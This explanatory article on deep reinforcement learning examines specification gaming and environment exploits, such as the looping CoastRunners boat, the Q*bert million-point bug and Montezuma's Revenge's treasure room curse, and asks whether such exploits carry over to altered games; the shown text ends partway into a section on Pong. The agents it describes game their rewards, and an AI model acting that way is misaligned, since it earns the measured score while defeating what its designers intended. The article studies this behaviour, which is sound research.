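# Environment-bound exploits in classic deep reinforcement learning and whether they transfer

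## What is an exploit in reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the training software gives the agent as it acts. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games, robots and, more recently, language models. They have usually tested it in games and physics simulators, because these are cheap to run and often faster than real time.

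An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring or the environment, against the designer's intention. For instance, an agent in the racing game CoastRunners drove its boat in circles for points and never finished the race. An exploit transfers if it also works outside the environment where the agent learned it, but few studies have directly tested whether this happens. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) noted that research on two standard test beds, the Atari games and the robot simulator MuJoCo, evaluates agents on exactly the environment in which they trained. Such an evaluation can show that an exploit earns reward in that environment, but not whether it would in another.

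### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In an invented boat race that lasts 60 steps, the agent picks an action at each step: steer left, steer right or hold course. The state is a complete description of the race at that step, including the boat's position and heading and which targets are still standing. The agent may receive only part of the state, such as the picture on the screen. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the field, calls that part an "observation". The dynamics are the rules by which an action in one state leads to the next state, including how far the boat moves, what a collision does to it and whether a knocked-down target comes back. After each step the agent gets a reward, which may be zero. The environment consists of these rules, the states in which a race can start, and the scoring.

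A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting the network's parameters. Add up the rewards of one race and the sum is the return:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₀

Chance can enter through the starting state, the dynamics or the policy itself, so the same policy may get different returns in different races. Its expected return is the probability-weighted average of these returns, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The designer's intention affects this search only where the designer has written it into the rewards and the rules.

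Suppose the race lasts 60 steps, and the boat needs all of them to reach the finish line, which gives a reward of 10. Near the start, three targets lie on a circle that the boat can complete in six steps. Each target gives a reward of 1 and reappears before the boat comes round again, so each lap gives 3 and ten laps give 30. Looping leaves no time to finish the race. The policy with the highest expected return therefore never goes near the finish line, and an algorithm that settles on looping is working correctly.

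*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a toy environment built on the same principle. A boat moves on a small square track and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, but stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing round the track. The environment also keeps a second score, called the performance function, which is hidden from the agent and counts clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion. An exploit can then be measured, because the visible reward rises while the hidden score stays flat. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reused the environment and trained its well-behaved agents on the hidden score, because an agent trained on the visible reward alone found the back-and-forth trick by itself. Most games have no such hidden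 score, so somebody has to watch the agent play and judge whether it is using an exploit.

There is a mathematical account of why looping pays. Designers often add small rewards along the way to a goal, a practice known as reward shaping, because a single reward at the very end gives the algorithm too little to learn from. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 about which extra rewards are safe to add. They have the form

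F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, φ is any function that assigns a number to each state (progress along the course, say), and γ is a discount on later rewards. Extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Set γ to 1 and follow the boat round a closed lap: every φ enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the lap pays nothing. Returning targets pay 3 for the same lap, and no choice of φ can reproduce that. Leike and colleagues suggest the same diagnosis for their toy track.

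### Exploits of the score and exploits of the environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, sorts exploits into two overlapping groups. In one group, the game runs as its makers intended, but the reward is at fault, and the agent maximises a score that doesn't reflect what the designers wanted. In one example, designers rewarded agents fighting battles in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The units of one enemy race regrow their shields, so the agents learned to avoid killing them, let the shields recover and attack again.

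In an environment exploit, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint that the designer assumed and never coded. Dharna and colleagues recount how simulated hide-and-seek players climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to their opponents' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The remedy is to fix the bug or add an explicit rule, whereas a score exploit calls for a new reward.

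Dharna and colleagues call the border between the groups "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment jointly define the task. In the invented race, a designer could stop the looping by changing the score so that each target earns points only once, or by changing the dynamics so that targets stay down after a hit. Looping earns 3 points whether we blame the score or the dynamics, so the boat's behaviour doesn't show which one is at fault.

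Real exploits can also be hard to classify as belonging to the environment or to the score. Some StarCraft agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environment exploit because the designers fixed it by changing the boundary rules, but they add that they would have classified it under the score if the designers had imposed a penalty instead. Early hide-and-seek agents ran away endlessly across an arena without edges. Their designers added both walls and a penalty, so that exploit could belong to either group.

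Other researchers use different categories. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which the agent takes advantage of a misspecified reward, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues treat misspecified rewards, simulator bugs and tampering as separate problems, and count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task. They also point out that whether a loophole matters depends on the purpose. In their example, from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, and it flipped the block over. That result is a success for someone comparing learning algorithms but useless to someone who wants stacked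 blocks.

The division into score and environment is more useful for studying transfer because it suggests where an exploit might survive. A flaw in the scoring rules should carry over to any version of the game that keeps those rules, including a faithful copy written from scratch, while a bug in the collision code should carry over only to versions that reuse that code. These expectations come from the definitions, though, and an exploit often needs both a generous rule and a particular layout to work.

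### Frozen policies and retraining

An exploit transfers if it still succeeds in an environment where the policy did not train. The cleanest test is to freeze the policy's parameters, run it in the new environment and record what it does. Kirk and colleagues call the general form of this zero-shot evaluation, and their definition rules out any training in the test environments or on data from them. A frozen policy can still react to what it sees, and one with a memory can adjust during an episode. The alternative is retraining, in which the researcher runs the learning algorithm again in the new environment.

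The literature also uses "transfer" more loosely. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines transfer learning as finding the best policy for a target environment using information from both a source environment and the target itself. That is a sensible engineering goal, but the definition doesn't distinguish between tricks the agent learned in the source environment and tricks it learned in the target, which a study of exploits needs to do.

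The invented race shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an agent has learned to loop on the original track, and a researcher tests the agent on three other tracks.

| Track | Frozen looping policy | Policy retrained on that track |
|---|---|---|
| Original: targets return | 30 | 30 |
| Targets stay down after one hit | 3 | 10 |
| Targets stay down; a buoy by the start pays 1 point per bump, one bump every three steps | 3 | 20 |
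| Targets return, but the water has a new colour that confuses the network | 0 | 30 |

On the track where targets stay down once hit, the frozen policy collects three points on the first lap, then circles for the remaining 54 steps without scoring. An agent retrained on that track finishes the race and earns 10 points. The exploit was environment-bound because it earned reward only in the states and dynamics in which the agent had learned it.

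An agent retrained on the track with the buoy learns to exploit the buoy and earns 20, twice the reward for finishing honestly. This is a new exploit, not a transferred one, because the frozen policy still earns 3 and the buoy trick doesn't depend on the loop. Somebody who saw only the retrained agents might wrongly report that the exploit had spread from one track to another. The two tracks share a learning algorithm that finds flaws and a designer who left some. Dharna and colleagues describe a real sequence like this in StarCraft, where agents went on to break the simulator itself after the designers had closed the shield loophole.

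On the recoloured track, the flaw is intact but the frozen policy earns nothing, because the network no longer recognises the images. A failed transfer therefore has at least two possible explanations: the flaw is gone, or it is still there but the policy cannot exploit it. One way to distinguish them is to write the exploit by hand as a fixed list of steering commands and replay it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar check for suspected simulator bugs, which is to ask whether a scripted policy can reproduce them. Here, the scripted loop would earn 30 on the recoloured track and 3 on the track where targets stay down.

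A second control is a policy with no exploit in it. If a boat that learned to finish the race also drops from 10 to 0 when the water changes colour, then the looping boat's failure is evidence about how neural networks handle colour, and only very weak evidence about exploits. The standard summary figure, the generalisation gap, is the expected return in training minus the expected return in testing, which is 27 for the looping policy on the track where targets stay down. It cannot separate these two explanations. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little if the scoring differs between the two environments.

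A middle course between freezing the old parameters and starting afresh is to continue training from them in the new environment. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes methods of this type and notes that experience from the source task biases which actions the agent explores in the target. Showing transfer would require a comparison with an agent trained from scratch. If an agent with a history of looping found the buoy much sooner, something would have carried over, perhaps a habit of circling back to whatever last gave a reward.

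### Four tests, from near to far

The test closest to the original setting starts the same game from a different state. If the boat starts 12 steps away from the targets, a frozen policy that steers back to them has time for eight laps and earns 24, while one that has only memorised a sequence of turns will circle in open water. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sorts such starting states into those the agent reaches in its own play, those the game allows but the agent's play does not reach, and those that no play could reach and the experimenter has to create in the simulator. Retraining is uninformative for this test because the rules and the scoring have not changed, so an algorithm that found the loop before will probably find it again.

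The next kind of transfer is to an altered version of the same game. Kirk and colleagues say that related environments may differ in their starting states, dynamics, observations and reward, while the set of actions stays the same. Leike and colleagues built a small example in which an agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and then faces a map where the bridge has moved by one cell. The example tests an ordinary skill, but the same design would work equally well for an exploit. The severity of an alteration depends on the training distribution, which is the range of environments and states the agent met while learning. Leike and colleagues note that an agent trained on many lava maps would need little generalisation to handle another. If the exploit still works in the altered game when the agent is frozen, it is robust to that particular change. Retraining the agent tests only whether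 the altered game still contains a flaw worth finding, which may or may not be the old one.

Another implementation of the same game or task is a further step away. It could be a port to different hardware, a second simulator, or the physical robot that the simulator imitates. These nominally share the same rules but implement them differently. In robotics, the difference between the simulator and the physical system is called the reality gap. Kirk and colleagues observe that going from simulation to reality generally changes the dynamics, the observations and the distribution of states, but probably not the reward. A frozen policy that exploits the score could therefore in principle still earn reward, whereas one that exploits a physics bug in the simulator no longer has that bug to use. Retraining on the physical robot cannot bring the bug back, although the policy may learn to exploit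 a loophole that exists only in the laboratory. The result for the frozen policy is also the one that matters in practice, since Kirk and colleagues expect many real deployments to train a policy in simulation and then use it without further learning.

The most distant test is a different game, where a frozen policy often cannot run at all. A network that outputs three steering commands, for example, has no way to choose among twelve buttons. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* notes that some transfer methods require the source and target to share states and actions, or need someone to supply a mapping between them. If two games share a screen format and a set of controls, a frozen looping policy can play the second, but it would succeed only if that game rewarded the same movements in response to similar pictures. The usual experiment is therefore to retrain the agent,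 and an exploit that appears in the second game is then evidence about the algorithm and about that game's flaws. To count as transfer, the exploit would have to appear sooner or more often than in an agent that had never seen the first game.

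## What did agents find in the boat race and in Atari games, and was it tried elsewhere?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the real experiment behind the boat that circled for points. The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game ran on Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents, and was part of an internal benchmark of racing games. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that the score would still reflect good racing.

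The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It steered in a wide circle and timed its laps to hit all three each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove against the direction of the race, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

CoastRunners is not an Atari game, so experiments on modified Atari games don't cover it. Some later accounts call it one. Dharna and colleagues, for example, place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator through which researchers usually run Atari games. Neither OpenAI's post nor the retelling by Dharna and colleagues reports a test of the agent on another track, and nobody appears to have published one.

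Dharna and colleagues ask whether the agent would have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon, and they answer "Likely not." This is a judgement about what an agent retrained on the changed course would learn, not about how the agent that had already learned to loop would behave there. It is plausible, because the loop needs several targets that reappear within reach of one circle, but it isn't a measurement. A different course might also have contained a different loop.

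The closest thing to a second track is the toy boat race described earlier. The agent that found the back-and-forth trick there, in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, had never been exposed to CoastRunners, so it found the exploit independently. The CoastRunners agent couldn't have played the toy race without changes, because that race supplies a coded map of a 5 × 5 grid and accepts four moves.

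OpenAI's post discusses transfer as a possible fix. An agent trained on many racing games might infer that such games usually reward finishing, and apply that expectation to CoastRunners. The post also warns that an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters, and act on that conclusion where the stakes are higher. These were proposals for research, and the post reports no experiment on either.

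### A million points in Q\*bert, from some starting conditions

More is known about an exploit in Q\*bert, because the researchers who found it ran the same trained network from many different starts. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and must change the colour of every cube by landing on it, while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games, including Q\*bert.

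They used an evolution strategy, an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. It ignores the rewards of individual steps and looks only at the total score of a game, but it searches for the same thing, a policy with a high return. The algorithm starts from a network with about 1.7 million parameters, written θ. It makes 798 copies, changes the parameters of each copy at random, lets each copy play one game, and ranks the copies by score. The best 50 copies determine the next network:

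θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the random change that produced the best copy, ε₂ the change that produced the second best, and so on. The number σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w add up to 1 and are smaller for lower-ranked copies. Because only the ranking counts, a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten.

Each game began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, so the agent didn't always face the same opening. A game continued after the agent lost a life, up to a limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours. They then froze each final network and evaluated it on 30 games, each of which also began with up to 30 idle steps.

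One of the Q\*bert networks found a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the cubes began to blink and the score quickly rose to nearly a million points within the time limit, when the game should have moved on to the second level.

In 22 of the 30 evaluation games, however, the network got a low score. Its parameters were identical in all 30, and only the starting conditions differed. The paper reports a mean score of 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, and we can work backwards from these figures. Let H be the average score in the eight games where the bug fired and L the average in the other 22. If scores varied little within each group, then

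Mean = (8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

Standard deviation = (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) ≈ 0.442 × (H − L) = 433,050

The second equation gives a difference of about 979,000 between H and L. Putting that into the first gives H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. Many statistics programs divide by 29 instead of 30 when calculating the standard deviation, which would give about 969,000 and 6,500. Both results fit the paper's description of scores near a million in some games and low scores in the rest, so probably no game ended near the reported mean.

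The mean is therefore a poor guide to how the network usually played. Another of the three Q\*bert networks averaged 16,673 points with a standard deviation of only 6, and from a typical start it would have beaten the network with the famous score.

These 30 games tested a frozen policy in the nearest kind of new setting, the same game from a different starting state. The exploit worked in 27% of them. The test was also easy because training had included the same range of idle starts, so an unfamiliar kind of opening can't explain the low scores.

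Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that the Arcade Learning Environment is fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always lead to the same result. The Q\*bert network was deterministic too, since it always chose the action with the highest output. If nothing else varied, the number of idle steps at the start determined the entire game, and a difference of a few steps would have decided whether the network scored a few thousand points or nearly a million.

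The training method may explain why such an unreliable policy survived. Each copy played only one game before being ranked, so a copy could reach the top by chance if it got a favourable number of idle steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Honest play was unstable too

The same paper contains a control which suggests that exploits are not especially fragile, despite the 22 low scores. The best Breakout network played as good players do, digging a hole through one side of the brick wall and sending the ball through it to collect many points quickly. From other starting conditions, it soon lost with only a few points. The table compares several of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained for the full ten hours.

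| Network | Mean score in 30 games | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert, best run (the scoring bug) | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Q\*bert, second-best run | 16,673 | 6 |
| Q\*bert, third run | 5,137 | 4,094 |
| Breakout, best run (the hole in the wall) | 105.7 | 158 |
| Breakout, second-best run | 80 | 143.4 |
| Pong, best run | 21 | 0 |
| Pong, second-best run | 11.2 | 17.8 |

The standard deviation of the scores is 1.6 times the mean for the Q\*bert bug and 1.5 times the mean for the best Breakout network. The second-best Pong network was also erratic, although the best one won every game by the maximum margin. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that their algorithm and the evolution strategy they compared it with often find solutions that aren't robust to noise in the game. Both the Q\*bert exploit and ordinary skill learned by the same method depended heavily on the starting state, so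 the evidence doesn't show that the exploit was more fragile.

The comparison is only rough, because Breakout and Q\*bert penalize mistakes differently and nobody trained a Q\*bert network to reach the same score without the bug, which may be impossible. A better control would start two Q\*bert networks from the same states, where both play the first level equally well but only one goes on to use the bug.

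An agent found another exploit in Q\*bert. It collected some points at the beginning and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the cycle over and over.

This trick seems to rely on two rules of the game: the agent gets points for the enemy, and points can earn an extra life. It should work in any version that keeps those rules and in which the enemy still follows the agent. This is only a prediction, as there seems to be no report of anyone trying the trick in another version. The paper also gives no success rate for it across starting states.

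The trick also depended on how the researchers set up training. They let a game continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several well-known Atari agents were trained with episodes that ended at the first lost life. An agent trained that way would have little chance of learning the baiting cycle, because its episode would end with the first jump.

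### Does the Q\*bert bug exist outside the emulator?

The agents played on an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console and runs the original game code. The bug should also appear on a real console if it is in the game code, but not if it is in the emulator. The arcade machine, which came before the home version, ran entirely different code.

In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, said that the behaviour didn't look right and that the arcade version probably wouldn't show it. He added that he wasn't familiar with the home version's code. The article mentions no attempt to check his opinion on an arcade machine.

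Hobbyists discussed whether the bug also occurs on the home console in an AtariAge forum thread started by LS650 (2018). One member suspected faulty emulation. Another remembered seeing the blinking mode once on real hardware, without knowing how he had triggered it. Nobody in the thread reported reproducing it. A single recollection is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the bug is in the game rather than the emulator.

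A 2020 post in the same thread proposes a mechanism. A countdown timer ends the level when it reaches zero. In memory, this timer comes directly after a list of horizontal positions for the objects that come down the pyramid. The enemy snake Coily occasionally moves two squares instead of one. If it does this just above the bottom row as the level is ending, it lands in a seventh row that doesn't exist. The game then keeps writing Coily's position over the timer, so the timer never reaches zero and the level never ends.

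The post's author called this a theory and hadn't yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows the contents of memory. The theory fits the evaluation results, since the bug would need the agent and Coily to be in particular places at a particular moment, and a few idle steps at the start could easily change that. It would also fit Davis's opinion, because the arcade code presumably arranged its memory differently. The obvious experiment is to record the button presses from one of the eight successful games and replay them with the same timing on a real console, but there seems to be no published attempt.

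### Montezuma's Revenge

At least something is known about several exploits in Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves through a maze of rooms, collects keys and treasure, and finishes each level in a treasure room. Rewards are so far apart that an agent pressing buttons at random rarely gets any, so researchers have used the game to test exploration methods.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the program plays a deterministic version of the game. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached, returns to a promising one by resetting the emulator, and explores from there. This produces recorded trajectories that may work only if nothing varies. The second phase trains a neural network to do as well as the recordings while the emulator adds disturbances. These include random idle starts and sticky actions, where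 the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one.

The program solved the first level in 57 of 100 exploration runs. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring trajectory used a bug known as the "treasure room curse". After a particular sequence of actions, the game no longer moves the player from the treasure room to the next level. Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing, and the player can collect them indefinitely.

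Separate runs thus found the same bug repeatedly, so the search finds it reliably on this emulator. But each run started from nothing, which makes this evidence about retraining. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the bug trajectories before the second phase because they inflated the scores, so we don't know whether a network could have learned to trigger the curse despite sticky actions. The networks trained on the remaining trajectories solved the first level in 99.8% of noisy evaluation games. Ecoffet and colleagues took the bug's name from a fan-made list of oddities in Atari games, so human players already knew of it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the flaw is in the game itself.

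The design of the search affected how much it used the bug. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave the program information about its position and level, and weighted its choices heavily toward states in the highest level reached so far, none of the top trajectories contained the curse. Networks trained on these trajectories, which covered three levels, went on to solve 49.7 levels on average. Their skills carried over well because the later levels are almost identical to the third. Use of the bug might have carried over too, but nobody tested this.

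Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using one recorded human game worth 71,500 points. Training began near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier as the agent improved. The agent finally scored 74,500. At one point it exploited a key that reappears after enough time, which let it take a route the human player hadn't.

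Salimans and Chen call the key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", but the notes OpenAI published with the project's code call it a flaw in the emulator. The difference matters for transfer because a flaw in the emulator wouldn't exist on a real console. Both descriptions are based on agents playing on the emulator, which can't show which description is correct.

Salimans and Chen tested the frozen agent under three kinds of disturbance:

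- With 0 to 30 random idle steps at the start, most games still reached at least the score of the human recording.
- With sticky actions, where the emulator repeated the last action with a probability of 25% at every frame, the average score fell to 10,000.
- With a random action 1% of the time, it fell to 8,400.

This agent coped with idle starts, which are almost the same disturbance that ruined 22 of the 30 Q\*bert games. Most of its games with idle starts matched the human score, so it probably still managed the key trick or found something just as good. The Q\*bert result therefore doesn't show that a short delay is enough to break every exploit.

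The two large drops in score are little evidence of whether the agent could still use the key. It used the key nearly nine minutes into a game of about twelve (4:25 in the double-speed video), and an agent that averages 10,000 points instead of 74,500 has probably lost most of its games long before then. Salimans and Chen measured the total score and didn't test the agent from a point shortly before the key's return. They add that human players also score much less under such disturbances, though human scores seem to fall less than the agent's did.

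*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reported a further bug that combines with the reappearing key. It occurs in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the player carries a key, jumps from the rope on the right and touches the platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The player can then go back to the first room, wait for the key to return and start again, without leaving the level.

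Because the bug is present in every level, an agent that learned it in one could perhaps use it in the next. Mhammedi and Cohan wanted their search to make progress, so they wrote a detector that recognises the bug on the screen and stops the algorithm from exploiting it. They also discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to keep the treasure room curse from affecting their evaluations. These filters make scores easier to compare, but they also remove the games that could show how reliably a trained network performs an exploit.

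### Bugs in the emulator

Some flaws in these benchmarks give agents no reward. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit on games, agents consistently got stuck in BattleZone and occasionally in Yar's Revenge. Once an agent was stuck, more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. The researchers attributed this to the emulator and dealt with it by stopping any game after five minutes without a reward. They found the problem by chance and thought other games might well contain similar ones.

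Other flaws penalize good play. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, reports that the score counter in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over when it passes a million points, and the Arcade Learning Environment records this as a reward of minus one million. The researchers fixed the error so that agents could learn to score higher.

The same paper describes a version of Go-Explore that learned to sacrifice lives, because dying carried no penalty and was a quick way past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room. It therefore often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the emulator prevents a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. The paper states that the original game doesn't have this bug. If so, sacrificing lives should work better on a real console than in the emulator where the agent learned it. The researchers didn't try this,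 and instead ended each of that agent's games at the first death.

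## What happens to an Atari agent when the game is slightly changed?

A trained Atari agent usually loses much of its score when researchers change the game slightly, even if people find the new version easier. The tests that show this are much larger than those in the previous section, but few of them involve a known exploit. Their results are also hard to interpret, since an agent may fail because the flaw is gone or because its whole policy has broken down.

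### Memorised action sequences

Since the Atari emulator is deterministic, an agent can do well without reacting to the screen. It only has to find a sequence of button presses that scores highly and repeat it in every game. An exploit learned this way would work only if everything before it happened exactly as it did in training.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues studied an algorithm they named the Brute, which exploits determinism. It treats the entire history of the game so far as its state and keeps a branching tree of the histories it has tried. In a deterministic game, trying an action once is enough to learn its exact result. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best path, then follows it, occasionally taking a random action in case there is a better one.

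Sticky actions prevent an agent from replaying a sequence of actions exactly. Machado and colleagues set the chance of repeating the previous action to 25% per frame and compared the Brute with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm whose neural network estimates the return from each action. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
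|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders when the games were deterministic, but lost about 90% or more of its score on both when randomness was added. DQN's scores barely changed, so it wasn't relying on a memorised sequence of actions.

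Machado and colleagues retrained each algorithm under sticky actions, so the table shows the effect of retraining. The Brute can't learn a good sequence when the same buttons lead to different results. They didn't test transfer, which would have meant taking a sequence the Brute had already learned and replaying it with sticky actions.

We can estimate how such a replay would go. Suppose an exploit needs 20 actions in a row, each different from the one before and each starting on an exact frame. The chance that all 20 go through on time is

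0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. But a sticky action usually arrives late and is rarely lost altogether. Agents typically choose an action and hold it for four frames, and the emulator draws again at each frame until the new action takes effect. The chance that an action never takes effect is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If the exploit tolerates delays of a few frames, the chance that all 20 actions take effect is

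(1 − 0.25⁴)²⁰ ≈ 0.92

Sticky actions should therefore destroy exploits that depend on exact timing and leave many others working.

The scoring bug in Q\*bert may depend on exact timing. Machado and colleagues, citing a personal communication, mention that agents can exploit bugs in Q\*bert with perfectly timed sequences of actions. They also point out that methods like the Brute still do well when games begin with a random number of idle steps, because everything after the start remains deterministic. The idle starts in the Q\*bert runs were therefore a milder test than sticky actions would have been, yet the exploit still failed in most of those games.

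### Other modes and easier games

Sticky actions don't change the game itself. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) ran an early test of frozen agents on altered games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, using the alternative modes that Atari's programmers built into many games for human players. The researchers trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, froze it, and ran it on other modes. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of those modes.

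In one Freeway mode, where the cars alternate between two speeds, the frozen agent got the chicken across the road 15.8 times per game, compared with 29.9 for an agent trained on that mode. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the frozen agent scored 259 and the agent trained on that mode scored 754. The comparison with newly trained agents matters because some modes are hard for any agent to learn. In a faster Freeway mode with harsher penalties for collisions, the frozen agent scored 0.1, but the agent trained there scored 0.0, so the frozen agent's failure is not evidence for or against transfer.

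In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents mostly on versions of the games that should be easier or no harder, to rule out difficulty as an explanation. They used HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games. HackAtari changes games without needing their source code by overwriting values in the emulator's memory while the game runs, for example to stop the cars in Freeway or change the colour of a boxer.

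The study covers 17 games. Its text gives the number of variants as 30 in one place and 32 in another, but the tables of scores list 32. The six main algorithms learn from the pixels on the screen:

- DQN and three relatives of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN) estimate the return of each action.
- PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly.

Blüml and colleagues also tested object-centric agents, which receive the positions of the objects in the game instead of the raw screen. The standard training was 200 million frames with 25% sticky actions, although some of the object-centric agents had only 40 million frames. They then froze all the agents and ran them on the variants, again with sticky actions, so memorised button sequences are unlikely to explain the results.

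The comparison with people uses data from 128 of the 160 players recruited online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The table compares average scores on the original game and on the variant.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
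| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Asterix: the player is Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

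Raw scores aren't comparable between games, so Blüml and colleagues also calculated a relative change:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

An agent's change in performance is the percentage change in its lead over random play from the original game to the variant, with random play scored separately on each. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO beats it by 38.6 points on the original and 5.6 on the variant, a change of about −85%. In Kangaroo, PPO's change is −100%, meaning it does no better than random play on the variant.

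When Blüml and colleagues tested people on variants of 15 games, people improved on 13 of them. The pixel-based agents did much worse on most of the same variants, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

### Exceptions, and a caution about the human players

SCoBots, object-centric agents that choose actions with a decision tree, lost only about 20% overall. IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average across the variants but scored zero on several, including the ones for Kangaroo and Bank Heist. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training procedure may have helped, but they didn't test this. Their paper is inconsistent about whether PPO used the same type of network as IMPALA, so a difference in networks could also be the cause.

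Some frozen agents scored far higher on a variant than on the original game. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, but PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Evidently, a habit of shooting at whatever appears can still work after the rules change, and can even earn a higher score, at least for some agents.

The human players read a page that explained the aim of the game, the scoring and the controls, while the agents had to infer everything from pixels and rewards. The paper's example page, for Freeway, even includes a warning that all the cars will be stopped. Only about eight people played each game, so many of the averages are imprecise. The comparison is good evidence that most of the variants aren't harder for people, but weaker evidence about how people and agents would compare if both had only the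 score to learn from.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can return shots by lining its own paddle up with the computer's.

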